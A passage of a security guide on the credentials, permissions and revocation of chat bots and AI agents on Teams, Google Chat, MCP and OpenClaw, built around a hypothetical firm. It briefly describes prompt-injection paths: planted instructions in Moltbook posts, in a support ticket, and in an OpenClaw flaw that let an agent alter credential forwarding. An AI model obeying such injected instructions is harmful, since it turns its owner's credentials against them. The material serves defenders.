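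The bot's ID comes from an app registration or from a managed identity, an account that Azure manages. Nobody can change the ID or reuse it for another bot. Since 31 July 2025, developers haven't been able to create multi-tenant bots, whose registrations accept accounts from any organisation, but existing ones still work. A new bot for the public Teams Store needs a single-tenant registration or a managed identity, according to Hin-V (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum.

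Only the home tenant can issue tokens for a single-tenant registration, so the hotel group may not control the identity that Larkfield's bot uses to send messages in Teams. The bot can use a second registration to sign users in or to read data through Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services. If it does, the bot could still answer messages after the hotel group disables that registration's service principal. An administrator should record which IDs the app package contains before an emergency.

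Entra issues tokens to both a Teams bot and the service that relays its messages. Each checks the other's token, so the bot doesn't need a signing secret like Slack's.

### Credentials for a Teams bot

A registration can have several credentials at once, and a thief needs only one of them.

| Credential | How the program gets a token | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Client secret | It sends the secret to Entra | A copy of the secret |
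| Certificate | It signs a request with a private key | A copy of the key |
| Managed identity | It asks Azure, which holds the credential | The ability to run code on the bot's host |
| Federated credential | It presents a token from another issuer that the app trusts | A token from that issuer in the bot's name |

With a managed identity or a federated credential, the developer has no long-lived Microsoft secret to store or lose. A managed identity generally requires the program to run on Azure, so Larkfield would have to move the program off its rented server. All new agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without much code, now use federated credentials, according to Microsoft's *Migrate agents that use Bot Framework skills to single-tenant app registrations*.

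If the bot asks people to sign in, it may also have delegated tokens, which let it act for those people. Microsoft can keep these tokens in the Azure Bot Token Store, and the program fetches them from there when needed. A search of the host's files won't find them, but someone who stole the bot's own credential could presumably fetch them as the program does.

### One team or the whole tenant

Teams also has *resource-specific consent*, which covers one team, chat or user, in addition to the delegated and tenant-wide application permissions that `Files.Read.All` illustrated. In Microsoft's example, a person who owns two teams gives an app access to the data of only one.

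Suppose the hotel group wants the assistant to summarise discussions in its Reservations team. Three permissions would let it read them.

| Permission | Type | Who approves it | What the assistant can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` | Resource-specific, application | An authorised person in the team | Channel messages in Reservations |
| `ChannelMessage.Read.All` | Delegated | A tenant administrator | Channel messages that the signed-in person can read |
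| `ChannelMessage.Read.All` | Application | A tenant administrator | Channel messages in all 40 teams, and in any team created later |

The first is enough for the job. With the third, someone who stole Larkfield's credential could read the personnel team's messages as well as the reservations team's, even if the personnel team had never used the assistant. The names of the two application permissions differ by one word, so an administrator could easily approve the wrong one.

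The assistant's access can still grow under resource-specific consent. If three more teams install it with the same permission, the same credential gives access to all four teams. The tenant's administrators may not notice, because these permissions are in the app package and don't appear in the Entra admin centre. They appear in the app's details in Teams, so a complete review has to check both the admin centre and those details.

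An app whose permissions are limited to one team can still delete that team's channels with `Channel.Delete.Group` and change the team's settings with `TeamSettings.ReadWrite.Group`.

Microsoft's page is inconsistent about who can approve resource-specific application permissions. The text limits approval to resource owners, but a table on the same page lists team owners or members, and any member of a chat. The hotel group could check which applies in its own tenant by trying to install an app from an ordinary member's account. Administrators can restrict consent to these permissions across the tenant, and a Microsoft notice from 2024 describes policies that allow it only for chosen apps. Delegated resource-specific permissions have no tenant-wide switch, and anyone authorised to install the app can approve them.

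OpenClaw, the open-source agent program that Kirk and Daly tested, requests `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` to receive every channel message, including those that don't mention it. Resolve AI's bot for investigating technical incidents can access messages only in the teams and chats where someone has installed it, according to the company's *App Permissions*. But the bot also needs `User.Read.All`, which covers user profiles throughout the tenant, to match people with their email addresses.

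### Ways to withdraw a Teams bot's access

| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a client secret | The app owner, or an application administrator in the home tenant | New tokens obtained with that secret | Issued tokens and the app's other credentials |
| Disable the service principal | An application administrator in the tenant concerned | New tokens for that tenant's data | Most issued tokens until they expire, and other tenants |
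| Withdraw consent | An Entra administrator, or a user for their own consent | That permission in new tokens | Issued tokens and resource-specific permissions |
| Block the app in the Teams admin centre | A Teams administrator | Use of the app in Teams | The service principal and its Entra permissions |
| Remove the app from a team | A team owner, or a member if the team allows it | The bot and its resource-specific permissions there | Other teams and tenant-wide permissions |

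If Larkfield's client secret leaks, the hotel group can't delete it, because the registration belongs to Larkfield's tenant. But the hotel group can disable the service principal in its own tenant without waiting for Larkfield. Disabling it is safer than deleting it, since a later consent could create a deleted service principal again.

A Teams administrator might instead block the app in the Teams admin centre, where they manage bots every day. Staff would no longer see the assistant, but if the app had the tenant-wide `ChannelMessage.Read.All` permission, a thief with the secret could still get a token and read messages through Microsoft Graph. The administrator can find the app's Entra permissions under a tab on its page in the admin centre, as Microsoft's *Understand the permissions of and the information accessed by Teams apps* describes, but may need a colleague with an Entra role to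 withdraw them.

An in-house bot's registration and service principal are in the same tenant, so disabling the service principal should stop the bot from getting both the tokens it needs to reply and those it needs to read data.

### How long issued tokens keep working

By default, Microsoft gives each Entra access token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, averaging 75, so that programs don't all request new tokens at once. In tenants that don't use Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of sign-in rules, the default is two hours for clients such as Teams. Azure caches managed identities' tokens for around 24 hours, so a change to a managed identity's permissions can take hours to take effect.

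A service that receives a token ordinarily verifies its signature and expiry time without checking with Entra whether anything has changed. Under Microsoft's *continuous access evaluation*, Entra and the receiving services notify each other of security changes, so a service can reject a token before it expires (Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*, 2026). Microsoft made the feature generally available in January 2022, but it only partly covers bots.

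When a bot acts under its own identity, continuous access evaluation works only for requests to Microsoft Graph. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it supports service principals for line-of-business apps, usually apps an organisation builds for itself, but not managed identities. The developer also has to opt in, after which the app's tokens contain an `xms_cc` claim with the value `cp1`.

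Access then ends early only if someone disables or deletes the service principal, or if Microsoft's risk detection rates it as high risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how an administrator can trigger that rating by marking the service principal as compromised with a PowerShell command. Deleting a secret or withdrawing consent does not end access early. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) warns that changing a secret doesn't affect tokens already issued.

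Early revocation may not work as described, even for a supported event. In a 2024 test for michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, a Graph token kept working after the tester deleted its service principal. The tester had no premium licence for workload identities and first suspected that early revocation required one, though Microsoft's documentation didn't mention this requirement. Collab365's account from September 2026 does mention licensing limits. An owner who plans to rely on early revocation can check it first by disabling a test app and timing how long its token keeps working.

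Delegated tokens have broader coverage. Microsoft lists Exchange, Teams and SharePoint as the first services to support the feature for users. It responds when an administrator disables or deletes the user's account or revokes all the user's refresh tokens, or when someone changes the user's password. It usually takes effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. It doesn't cover guest accounts, so a bot that acts for an outside consultant may keep its access until the token expires.

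Microsoft lets tokens with this protection last much longer, between 20 and 28 hours. The program chooses whether to request such a token, and neither Entra nor the receiving service requires one. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that ERNW, a German security company, found the relevant claim in only 33 of 740 tokens for Microsoft's own services. The count doesn't cover customers' bots, but it is a good reason to check a bot's tokens rather than assume they have this protection.

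### Entra Agent ID and the agent registry

Microsoft also has an identity type for AI agents, Entra Agent ID, which became generally available in 2026. An organisation creates a *blueprint*, which holds the credentials and settings for a type of agent, and then creates agent identities from it. Developers can make blueprints for Teams agents in the Developer Portal for Teams. A blueprint's credential can give access to all the agents made from it, so an inventory should list that credential separately from the agents.

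Every blueprint and agent identity must have at least one *sponsor* at creation, who is responsible for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether the organisation still needs it. Owners and managers are optional. An *owner* manages the settings and credentials, while a *manager* can request access for the agent but can't change or delete it.

| Power | Sponsor | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Disable an agent identity | Yes | Yes |
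| Enable it again | No | Yes |
| Delete it, with the option to restore it | Yes | Yes |
| Restore it, or delete it permanently | No | Yes |
| Change its sponsors | Yes | Yes |
| Manage its credentials | No | Yes |

A reservations manager who sponsors an agent could therefore stop it during an incident without any technical role, but would need an owner or administrator to restart it. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, dates the clarification about re-enabling agents to 4 September 2026. The version of the documentation for Azure in China is inconsistent. It says that only owners can re-enable an agent, but then lists "enabling" among sponsors' powers.

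A sponsor can be a person or a group. Since general availability, only Microsoft 365 groups and groups with dynamic membership, whose members Entra selects by rules, have been allowed as sponsors (Microsoft, *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities*, 2026). A person who creates an agent through another program without naming a sponsor automatically becomes its sponsor. Microsoft provides workflows that transfer sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. These could help avoid cases like Larkfield's Telegram bot, which is still in a former contractor's name, although a sponsor who knows nothing about the agent would still meet the sponsorship rules.

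Administrators can disable a blueprint as well as individual agents. Disabling a multi-tenant blueprint in all tenants may cause agents in other companies to fail, according to a later Entra Diff entry. A vendor could use this option to stop a compromised product everywhere.

In May 2026, Microsoft made Agent 365, its service for managing AI agents, generally available and began moving the agent registry there from Entra. Microsoft began retiring the old interface for registering agents on 15 June, and warned in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* that agents not registered again by then would stop working. The replacement requires an Agent 365 licence, according to Topedia's *Retirement of the agentRegistry API and new licensing requirements*. An administrator needs the AI Administrator role to see all agents in Agent 365 and the Agent ID Administrator role to see all agent identities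 in Entra.

Some of the registry's features were still previews in November 2026. Microsoft (2026) says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. Microsoft is extending Agent IDs to agents from companies such as Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rollout is due to finish in December. Every new agent in Copilot Studio now gets an Agent ID, and organisations can't opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*. A custom Teams bot with an ordinary app registration may have neither an Agent ID nor a sponsor until someone migrates it, so the registry alone isn't enough to compile a full list of bots.

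Connecting the registry to other platforms can create new credentials. In June 2026, Microsoft instructed administrators who wanted to list agents from Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, to create an access key with permission to run and delete those agents. That key also needs an entry in the inventory. In November, Microsoft announced a way to connect supported platforms without a stored key.

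### Google Chat: acting as the app or as a person

A Google Chat bot normally acts through a *service account*, an account for a program instead of a person. The developer creates this account in a Google Cloud project and configures the bot's name and the address of its program there too. Google signs the requests it sends to that address. The program can check the signature with Google's public keys, so the program needs no signing secret.

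Google offers two ways for the bot to act as itself and two for it to act as a person.

| Method | Identity | Who approves it | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| App authentication with `chat.bot` | The bot | Nobody beyond those who install it | Spaces the bot belongs to |
| App authentication with `chat.app` scopes | The bot | A Workspace administrator, once for the organisation | Depends on the scope |
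| User authentication | A named person | That person, if the administrator's rules allow it | Conversations the person can open |
| Domain-wide delegation | Any user whom the program names | A Workspace super administrator | Conversations any user can open |

With the `chat.bot` scope, Larkfield's assistant can answer staff who mention it in a space, but it can't read the whole conversation. Administrator-approved scopes let it do more under its own name. For example, `chat.app.memberships` lets it manage a space's members, and `chat.app.messages.readonly` lets it read messages, which an assistant could use to summarise discussions without acting for any employee.

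User authentication uses the usual OAuth consent screen, so a thief who copied five employees' tokens could act only as those employees, within the scopes they had approved.

*Domain-wide delegation* removes the consent screen. A super administrator enters the service account's client ID and a list of scopes in the Workspace Admin console, and the program can then request a token for any user in the organisation. If the chain delegates `chat.messages.readonly` to Larkfield's service account, someone who steals the account's key could request a token for each of the 60 employees and read their messages, including private ones. The administrator can restrict the scopes but can't limit the delegation to one department. Google recommends other methods where possible. The `chat.bot` scope is enough for a bot that only answers questions.

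The key in this example is a file containing a private key. It has no expiry date by default, and one service account can have up to ten keys. A program on Google Cloud can use its service account without a key file, and one hosted elsewhere can often use federation, as on Azure. Since May 2024, Google has blocked the creation of these keys by default in new Google Cloud organisations, although administrators can lift the block.

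### Who can stop a Google Chat bot

| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable or delete a key | Someone who manages service account keys in the Cloud project | New tokens obtained with that key | Issued tokens and other keys |
| Disable the service account | A service account administrator in the project | The bot's own access, including its issued tokens | Tokens from user authentication |
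| Remove the delegation | A Workspace super administrator | New tokens for that organisation's users through delegation | The bot's access as itself |
| Withdraw approval of the app's scopes | A Workspace administrator | The administrator-approved scopes in that organisation | The `chat.bot` scope and other organisations |
| Block the app's OAuth client | A Workspace administrator | The app's access to Google data on behalf of users | The bot's access as itself |
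| Disable the Chat app | Someone who can edit its configuration in the project | Use of the bot in every organisation | The service account and its keys |

Google's access tokens usually last an hour. Deleting a stolen key doesn't cancel tokens the thief has already obtained with it, so Google tells owners to disable the service account if they need to stop those tokens. This also stops the real bot, but the owner can enable the account again once the bot has a new key. If the account had domain-wide delegation, a super administrator should remove that as well. Google says changes to delegation can take up to 24 hours but are usually faster.

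The chain's administrators can remove the delegation, withdraw the approved scopes and stop staff from using the bot. They can't disable the key or the service account, because both are in Larkfield's Cloud project. Larkfield's control depends on where its developer created the project. If the project belongs to the firm's Google Cloud organisation, another administrator there can take it over when the developer leaves. If the developer created it with a personal Google account, the firm may find it as hard to recover as the Telegram bot.

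## Credentials for the model, the tools and the host

If the office manager removes Larkfield's assistant from Slack, only the Slack bot token stops working. The other seven credentials on the assistant's server remain valid, and no chat administrator can revoke the model key or the tokens for the document store and the support system.

None of the access in this table ends when someone removes the bot from a chat.

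| Credential | What it grants | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | Requests at the account holder's expense, and sometimes stored files and logs | An administrator of the account or project at the model provider |
| Email token | Reading mail, sending it, or both | The mailbox's owner or the organisation's email administrator |
| Document token | Files that the person or service account behind it can open | That person, or the store's administrator |
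| Code token | Reading or changing source code | The person who created it, and sometimes an administrator |
| Ticket token | Customers' messages and details, and often changes to tickets | The support system's administrator |
| MCP token | The tools of one MCP server, within the token's scopes | Whoever runs the service that issued it |
| Access to the host | Every credential the program stores there | The host's operator, who can close the access but can't cancel copies |

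### The model provider's key

Someone who steals a model key can run up charges and, depending on the provider and the key's permissions, may also be able to read files the bot has uploaded or logs of past conversations. The owner should therefore find out what the provider stores and which keys give access to it.

Many providers let customers divide an account into projects, each with its own keys and sometimes its own spending limit. If the assistant has a separate project, its key shouldn't give access to files in Larkfield's other projects. If the assistant normally costs £40 a month and the firm sets a limit of £100, someone who stole the key could spend about £60 before the provider refused further requests, but the assistant would then stop answering too. Some limits only trigger a warning, so the developer should check which kind the provider offers.

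Some providers also issue administrative keys that can create other keys. A bot that only queries a model doesn't need one. If someone steals an administrative key, the owner should also look for keys the thief created with it.

A bot may use a person's login instead of an API key. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, can sign in with either an API key or a claude.ai account. If a firm's bot depends on an employee's personal account, the firm may need that employee's help to cut off the bot's access to the model.

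### Tokens for email, documents, code and tickets

Someone who can read a mailbox can often get into the owner's other accounts by requesting a password reset and opening the link that arrives. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Cruz warns that anyone who takes over an agent with access to a mailbox can read the owner's mail and send messages in the owner's name.

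A code repository token can also let a thief steal other credentials. If Larkfield's server automatically installed new versions of the assistant from a repository, a thief whose token allowed changes to that repository could add code to copy every credential on the server. A read-only token wouldn't allow this, but it would expose the code and any secrets in it.

The head of support can withdraw her consent for the document store token, but a ticket token that belongs to a service account doesn't depend on one user's consent, so an administrator has to revoke it.

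People may connect a tool for one task and forget that other tasks can use it. According to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scheduled routines in Claude Code run with every connected credential. If someone connects a mailbox to draft one letter, an unattended job that reads web pages may also have access to it. When an outside vendor runs the bot, tool tokens may share a host with other customers' tokens, as in the 2025 theft from the chat service Drift.

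### How MCP issues a token

Many bots reach their tools through MCP, the protocol behind Slack's own server for AI clients. The current version went live on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In MCP, the bot's program is the *client*, the *MCP server* offers the tools, and an *authorisation server* issues the tokens. One company may run both servers, or it may run the MCP server and rely on another company for the authorisation server.

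Suppose Larkfield's document store offers an MCP server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the assistant gets a token in four steps:

1. The assistant's program sends a request without a token. The MCP server rejects it and tells the program where to find the name of its authorisation server.
2. The program sends the head of support's browser to that authorisation server, with the scopes it wants and the MCP server's address in a field called `resource`.
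3. Once she approves, the program exchanges a code for a token, as in Slack's OAuth procedure, and gives the MCP server's address again.
4. The program presents the token with every request. The MCP server must check that the token is meant for that server before it responds.

Because of the last check, a token for the document store shouldn't work at the support system's MCP server, even if one authorisation server issues tokens for both. This depends on each company following the rules. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and some authorisation servers don't support the `resource` field, though clients must send it anyway.

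Scopes can accumulate, much as they do on Slack. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the program should normally ask for a new token with both the old scopes and the missing one. After several such requests, the token may allow much more than the person first approved.

Under the Model Context Protocol, the operator of an authorisation server decides how it works, so the way to revoke a token varies. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens.

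The same document forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token to another service. For example, if an archive company holds the document store's old contracts, the store's MCP server needs a separate token from the archive's authorisation server to fetch one.

If services accepted each other's tokens, a thief who broke into one could use its tokens at the others. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives further reasons for the ban. The archive's log might attribute a request to the wrong party, which would make a theft harder to investigate. The archive might also wrongly treat the token as already checked by the document store, a version of the confused deputy problem. A client whose token worked directly at the archive could bypass the document store's monitoring and rate limits.

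One connection can depend on two tokens that different people control. If the head of support revokes the assistant's token, the document store may still have its own token for the archive.

Many MCP servers run on the bot's host and communicate with its program directly. They don't use this procedure but take credentials from the host's environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. *MCP's Identity Crisis*, an engineer's blog post (peteski22, 2025), shows configurations for the GitHub, Grafana and Stripe MCP servers, each with a fixed token or key. Deleting the GitHub server from the bot's settings would leave its token valid. A local MCP server also runs with the privileges of the program that starts it, so it may be able to read every other tool's credentials.

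### Where OpenClaw stores its credentials

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can keep nearly all these kinds of credential on one host. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack. Its central program, the *gateway*, connects these apps to the model and the tools. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), someone who controls the gateway can reach every component it connects. The gateway's own token or password should therefore come first in any list of OpenClaw credentials.

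OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* describes where the others are, as of September 2026.

| Credential | Where OpenClaw keeps it |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp session | A file for each account |
| Telegram bot token | The configuration file, the environment or a separate file |
| Discord bot token | The configuration file, the environment or another store that the configuration refers to |
| Slack tokens | The configuration file or the environment |
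| Model logins and keys | Mainly a database for each agent |
| MCP access and refresh tokens | A database that all the agents share |

In February, OpenClaw still stored model logins in a plain-text JSON file, according to a copy of its earlier documentation. It now keeps them in a database, but still tells owners to assume that anything in its folder may contain secrets. The folder also holds transcripts, which can include passwords that people pasted into a chat. OpenClaw automatically removes secrets it recognises from logs and transcripts, but it may miss some.

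OpenClaw advises owners to encrypt the disk and let only their own account read the folder. Encryption protects the credentials if someone steals a laptop that is switched off, but it doesn't stop a malicious program that runs under the owner's account.

*Skills*, downloadable add-ons for OpenClaw, can be such programs. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that researchers found 341 malicious skills in the public registry and later more than 800, about a fifth of the total. The campaign mainly targeted a file of credentials. Auth0, which sells identity software, also says that OpenClaw stores every API key in one plaintext file. The September documentation instead lists several files and databases, but a program with the owner's access could probably read them all.

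### Exposed instances in early 2026

In the last week of January 2026, OpenClaw spread quickly, and many owners put its control page on the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January. Cruz scanned daily from 27 January to 8 February and found more than 30,000 distinct instances. That total doesn't show how many were online at once.

Most of the instances Censys saw still required a token from visitors, but others had no such protection. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages and obtained credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites scans that found more than 900 gateways without authentication, which leaked API keys, OAuth tokens and conversations. These reports describe leaks from hundreds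 of instances, far fewer than the tens of thousands that were visible.

Much larger estimates have weaker support. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a report of more than 500,000 instances in late March. According to Claw Times, an executive at Cato Networks, a security company, got a figure of almost half a million by running a Censys search during an interview. But longform.social puts Censys's count at 63,070 on 31 March, about an eighth as many. It also gives a February figure of 135,000 from SecurityScorecard, another security company. Different search methods may explain the gaps, but none of these totals measures how many instances a stranger could have controlled.

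Cruz thinks many owners exposed OpenClaw to the internet because they wanted to use it from anywhere. Some put another server in front of it, which made outside visitors appear to be on the same machine and could let them in without logging in. Others set a password, but OpenClaw accepted passwords as short as one letter.

### What OpenClaw's maintainers changed

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, people filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, so the total partly reflects how closely researchers were looking. In another study, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), problems with secrets made up 6.7 per cent of the weaknesses.

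The first version called OpenClaw removed the option to run the gateway without authentication, according to release notes that Cruz quotes. However, Mintlify's *Security Guide* lists a "None" mode for development, so owners should check their own settings.

In March, the maintainers fixed two leaks of the gateway's token. The macOS app had put the token in a web address and in the browser's storage, according to GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp*. The codes owners used to connect a device had also contained the gateway's long-lived token or password. GitLab's *GHSA-7h7g-x2px-94hj* (2026) warns that anyone who found such a code in a chat history or screenshot could recover it. Updating OpenClaw doesn't cancel a leaked token, so an owner who shared one of these codes should replace the token too.

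Since version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw has let agents change by themselves only the settings on an approved list. Earlier versions had a list of protected settings instead, but it was incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* explains that a prompt injection could have made an agent with access to the gateway tool change how OpenClaw forwarded credentials, and that the change could have survived a restart.

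OpenClaw also ignores model keys in the settings files of untrusted project folders. Otherwise, a downloaded project could make the agent use an attacker's account at the model provider, where the attacker might be able to read the owner's conversations.

These fixes protect only owners who install them. In February, SecurityScorecard found that many exposed instances were running outdated versions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

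### The Moltbook database

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that launched in late January 2026. On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained 1.5 million API tokens for agent accounts belonging to about 17,000 people.

A stranger with one of these tokens could post and send messages as the agent. The tokens worked only on Moltbook, so they didn't give access to the agent's host, its model or its accounts on other chat platforms. But the database also contained 4,060 private conversations, and agents had shared OpenAI keys in some of them. Those keys could work outside Moltbook, and Moltbook couldn't revoke them.

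Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC. Moltbook secured the table containing the tokens 83 minutes later and the last exposed tables at 01:00. Wiz doesn't say when the exposure began. Censys dates Moltbook's launch to 27 January, so the tokens were probably exposed for no more than five days. Securing the database didn't cancel any tokens people had already copied, and Wiz doesn't mention Moltbook replacing them.

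Until 00:44, strangers could also edit any post. Someone could have put hidden instructions in posts that thousands of agents read, and an agent that followed them might have used its own credentials to carry them out. Wiz tested the access by changing a post, but doesn't report any such attack.

### Sender allowlists and approval by chat

An agent that can use sensitive tools needs a way to ignore strangers. OpenClaw can do this with a *sender allowlist*, a list of chat accounts whose messages it accepts. A new person can join the list by messaging the bot and receiving a *pairing code*, which the owner then approves. The code expires after an hour, and each messaging app can have only three requests waiting, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model*.

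Everyone on the list may be able to use the same tools. OpenClaw warns that any approved sender in a shared Slack workspace can make the agent run commands or open files, within the agent's own limits. It therefore assumes one trusted operator per gateway, and recommends separate gateways and credentials for people who don't trust each other. If Larkfield used OpenClaw, its staff and customers should use separate gateways.

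Claude Code has a similar feature called channels, which was still a research preview in November 2026. Suppose Larkfield's developer connects Claude Code on his laptop to a new Telegram bot so he can give it work from his phone. The laptop stores the bot's token, and he uses a pairing code to add his Telegram account to the allowlist.

Claude Code asks for permission before it uses certain tools. A channel can forward these requests to the chat if its developer has added that option, according to Anthropic's *Channels reference*. This means "Anyone who can reply through the channel can approve or deny tool use", as Anthropic's guide to channels puts it. The guide tells users to allow only senders they trust with that authority.

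The developer's Telegram account is then a credential for the agent. Someone who took it over, perhaps through a SIM swap, could ask Claude Code to run a command on the developer's laptop and then approve the request. They could not answer prompts to trust a project or connect an MCP server, because those appear only on the laptop, according to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of the reference. The summary also advises programs to check the sender's identity instead of the group's, since otherwise anyone in an approved group could give the agent instructions.

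Replacing the Telegram bot's token wouldn't remove anyone from the allowlist. If the developer had added a colleague who later left Larkfield, closing her Slack account wouldn't affect her Telegram account, so he would have to remove her from the allowlist on his laptop.

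## Assigning the least privilege that works

Larkfield's assistant mostly answers questions about refunds and booking settings, but its document store token gives it access to everything the head of support can open. Under the *principle of least privilege*, a program or person should have only the access the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). To apply it to a bot, someone has to decide what the bot's job is and then find the matching permissions on each platform.

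### From tasks to grants

An owner can do this in six steps:

1. List the bot's tasks, and name a person who needs each one.
2. List the API calls that the program makes for each task.
3. Find the narrowest scope and permission that allow each call.
4. Limit the places where the bot can use them, such as channels and folders.
5. Limit how long each credential lasts.
6. Remove any access that the bot doesn't use.

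For the second step, the developer can list the calls behind each function that the program offers the model, because the model can use only those functions. The owner therefore doesn't have to predict what people will ask. If one of the functions runs any command the model writes, there are too many possible calls to list usefully, and the developer should first replace that function with narrower ones.

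The third step can have more than one right answer. Let *A(F)* be the set of operations that a grant *F* allows. The grant is sufficient for a task *T* if *T ⊆ A(F)*, and it is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of *A(F)*. Two minimal grants can each allow something that the other doesn't. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2 per cent on Google. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these figures don't show how often the owner of a real bot faces this choice.

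One such task is managing app registrations on Graph. One minimal grant allows 243 operations, of which 153 change something. The other allows 297, but only 20 change anything. An owner who mainly fears damage would choose the second, and one who mainly fears disclosure might choose the first. The choice is easier for editing a message in a Teams channel, where one minimal grant allows 6 operations and the other allows 265. Microsoft's privilege ratings may not reveal such a gap, since Xu found two minimal grants for another task, with 11 and 355 operations, at the same level.

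A developer might ask a language model to pick the scopes. Xu offered six models a mixture of minimal and larger grants. They chose a minimal grant 99.0 per cent of the time, but chose the grant that allowed the fewest operations only 74.1 per cent of the time. In a separate test with only minimal grants, they chose the narrowest 54.6 per cent of the time when they saw just the permissions' names, and 79.9 per cent of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. The same count would probably help a person approving the scopes.

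The last two steps deal with access that lasts longer than the bot needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes least privilege over a credential's whole life from the authorisation of each call, because a token can pass every check during a task and still be valid long after the task ends. The owner can use the bot's usage logs to find permissions it never uses. If a task comes up only once a year, the owner can grant its permission when the task is due.

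### Larkfield's grants before and after

Suppose Larkfield's developer goes through these steps with the office manager. They agree on four tasks: answering staff in Slack, answering customers on Discord and Telegram, finding help articles, and opening tickets.

| Credential | Before | After | Task that justifies what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack bot token | `chat:write`, `app_mentions:read`, `channels:history` and `files:read`, in nine channels | `chat:write` and `app_mentions:read`, in #support | Answering staff who mention the assistant |
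| Discord bot token | Permission total 68608 in most channels, with the Message Content intent | Permission total 3072 in #help, without the intent | Answering customers who mention the assistant |
| Telegram bot token | Every Bot API method, with privacy mode on | No change | Answering customers' commands in the group |
| Document store token | Reading and editing whatever the head of support can | Reading one folder of help articles, through a service account | Finding answers |
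| Support system token | Reading, changing and deleting all tickets | Creating tickets | Opening tickets |
| Model key | The firm's whole account with the provider | One project with a monthly limit of £100 | Composing answers |
| Slack and Telegram request secrets | Verifying incoming requests | No change | Every task that starts with a message |

To drop the old Slack scopes, the developer has to revoke the token, reinstall the app and have someone add the assistant back to #support. On Discord, the volunteer has to deny the assistant's role the View Channel permission in every channel except #help. In #help, he also has to deny it Read Message History, because @everyone may still grant that permission.

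The reduced privileges protect the document store most. A customer who tricks the assistant can now obtain only articles that Larkfield would be happy to publish. But a thief who copied the credentials file could still post as the assistant on all three platforms, because the assistant needs permission to post there.

### Whose access, and how many credentials

A bot token or service account suits a task that is the same for everyone, such as finding a help article. A delegated token is better when the answer should depend on who is asking. If Larkfield's staff wanted the assistant to search internal contracts, each employee could approve a token, and the program would use the token of whoever asked. The firm would then have about twenty more tokens to protect.

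The firm could also run separate bots for staff and customers, on separate hosts, so that a thief who broke into the customers' bot would find no Slack token there. This separation helps less if one bot reads what the other writes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions spread across several agents in a company may combine. At Larkfield, a customer could get the customers' bot to open a ticket containing a hidden instruction. If the staff bot read tickets and could search contracts, it might follow that instruction.

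If a bot has separate credentials for reading and writing, its owner can stop it from changing anything while it continues to answer questions. The owner can also make the write credential expire sooner. The separation helps against theft only if the two credentials are stored apart. A small bot like Larkfield's, which reads articles in one system and creates tickets in another, already has separate credentials.

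### All messages or only mentions

A bot that receives every message can follow a conversation, so people don't have to repeat themselves when they ask it something. But it may need very few of those messages. Chou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bots can Snoop*, studied a Discord bot that posted links to programming tutorials when a message began with `?go`. Of the 246,685 messages in its group, 580 (0.24 per cent) began that way. The bot could also read the rest, including one in which someone had accidentally pasted an email address. Its developers moved it to slash commands in January 2022, and it now receives only those.

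On Telegram, 718 of the 1,577 bots in the study had privacy mode turned off. About 3.6 per cent of users met one of these bots in more than one group, so that bot's developer could have linked what they wrote in each. The data covers public groups from 2015 to 2019, so the proportions may differ now.

Chou and colleagues also compared what bots in group chats could see on several services.

| Service | Messages the bot can read | What it learns about the sender | End-to-end encryption with a bot present |
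|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | By default, commands to it and service messages | Identity | No |
| Slack | With the narrower scope, only mentions | An identifier not directly linked to a profile | No |
| Discord | By default, only mentions and commands | Identity | No |
| LINE | Everything | Identity | No |
| Keybase | Mentions and registered commands | Username | Yes |
| WhatsApp, Viber and Signal, through unofficial bots | Everything | Identity | Yes |

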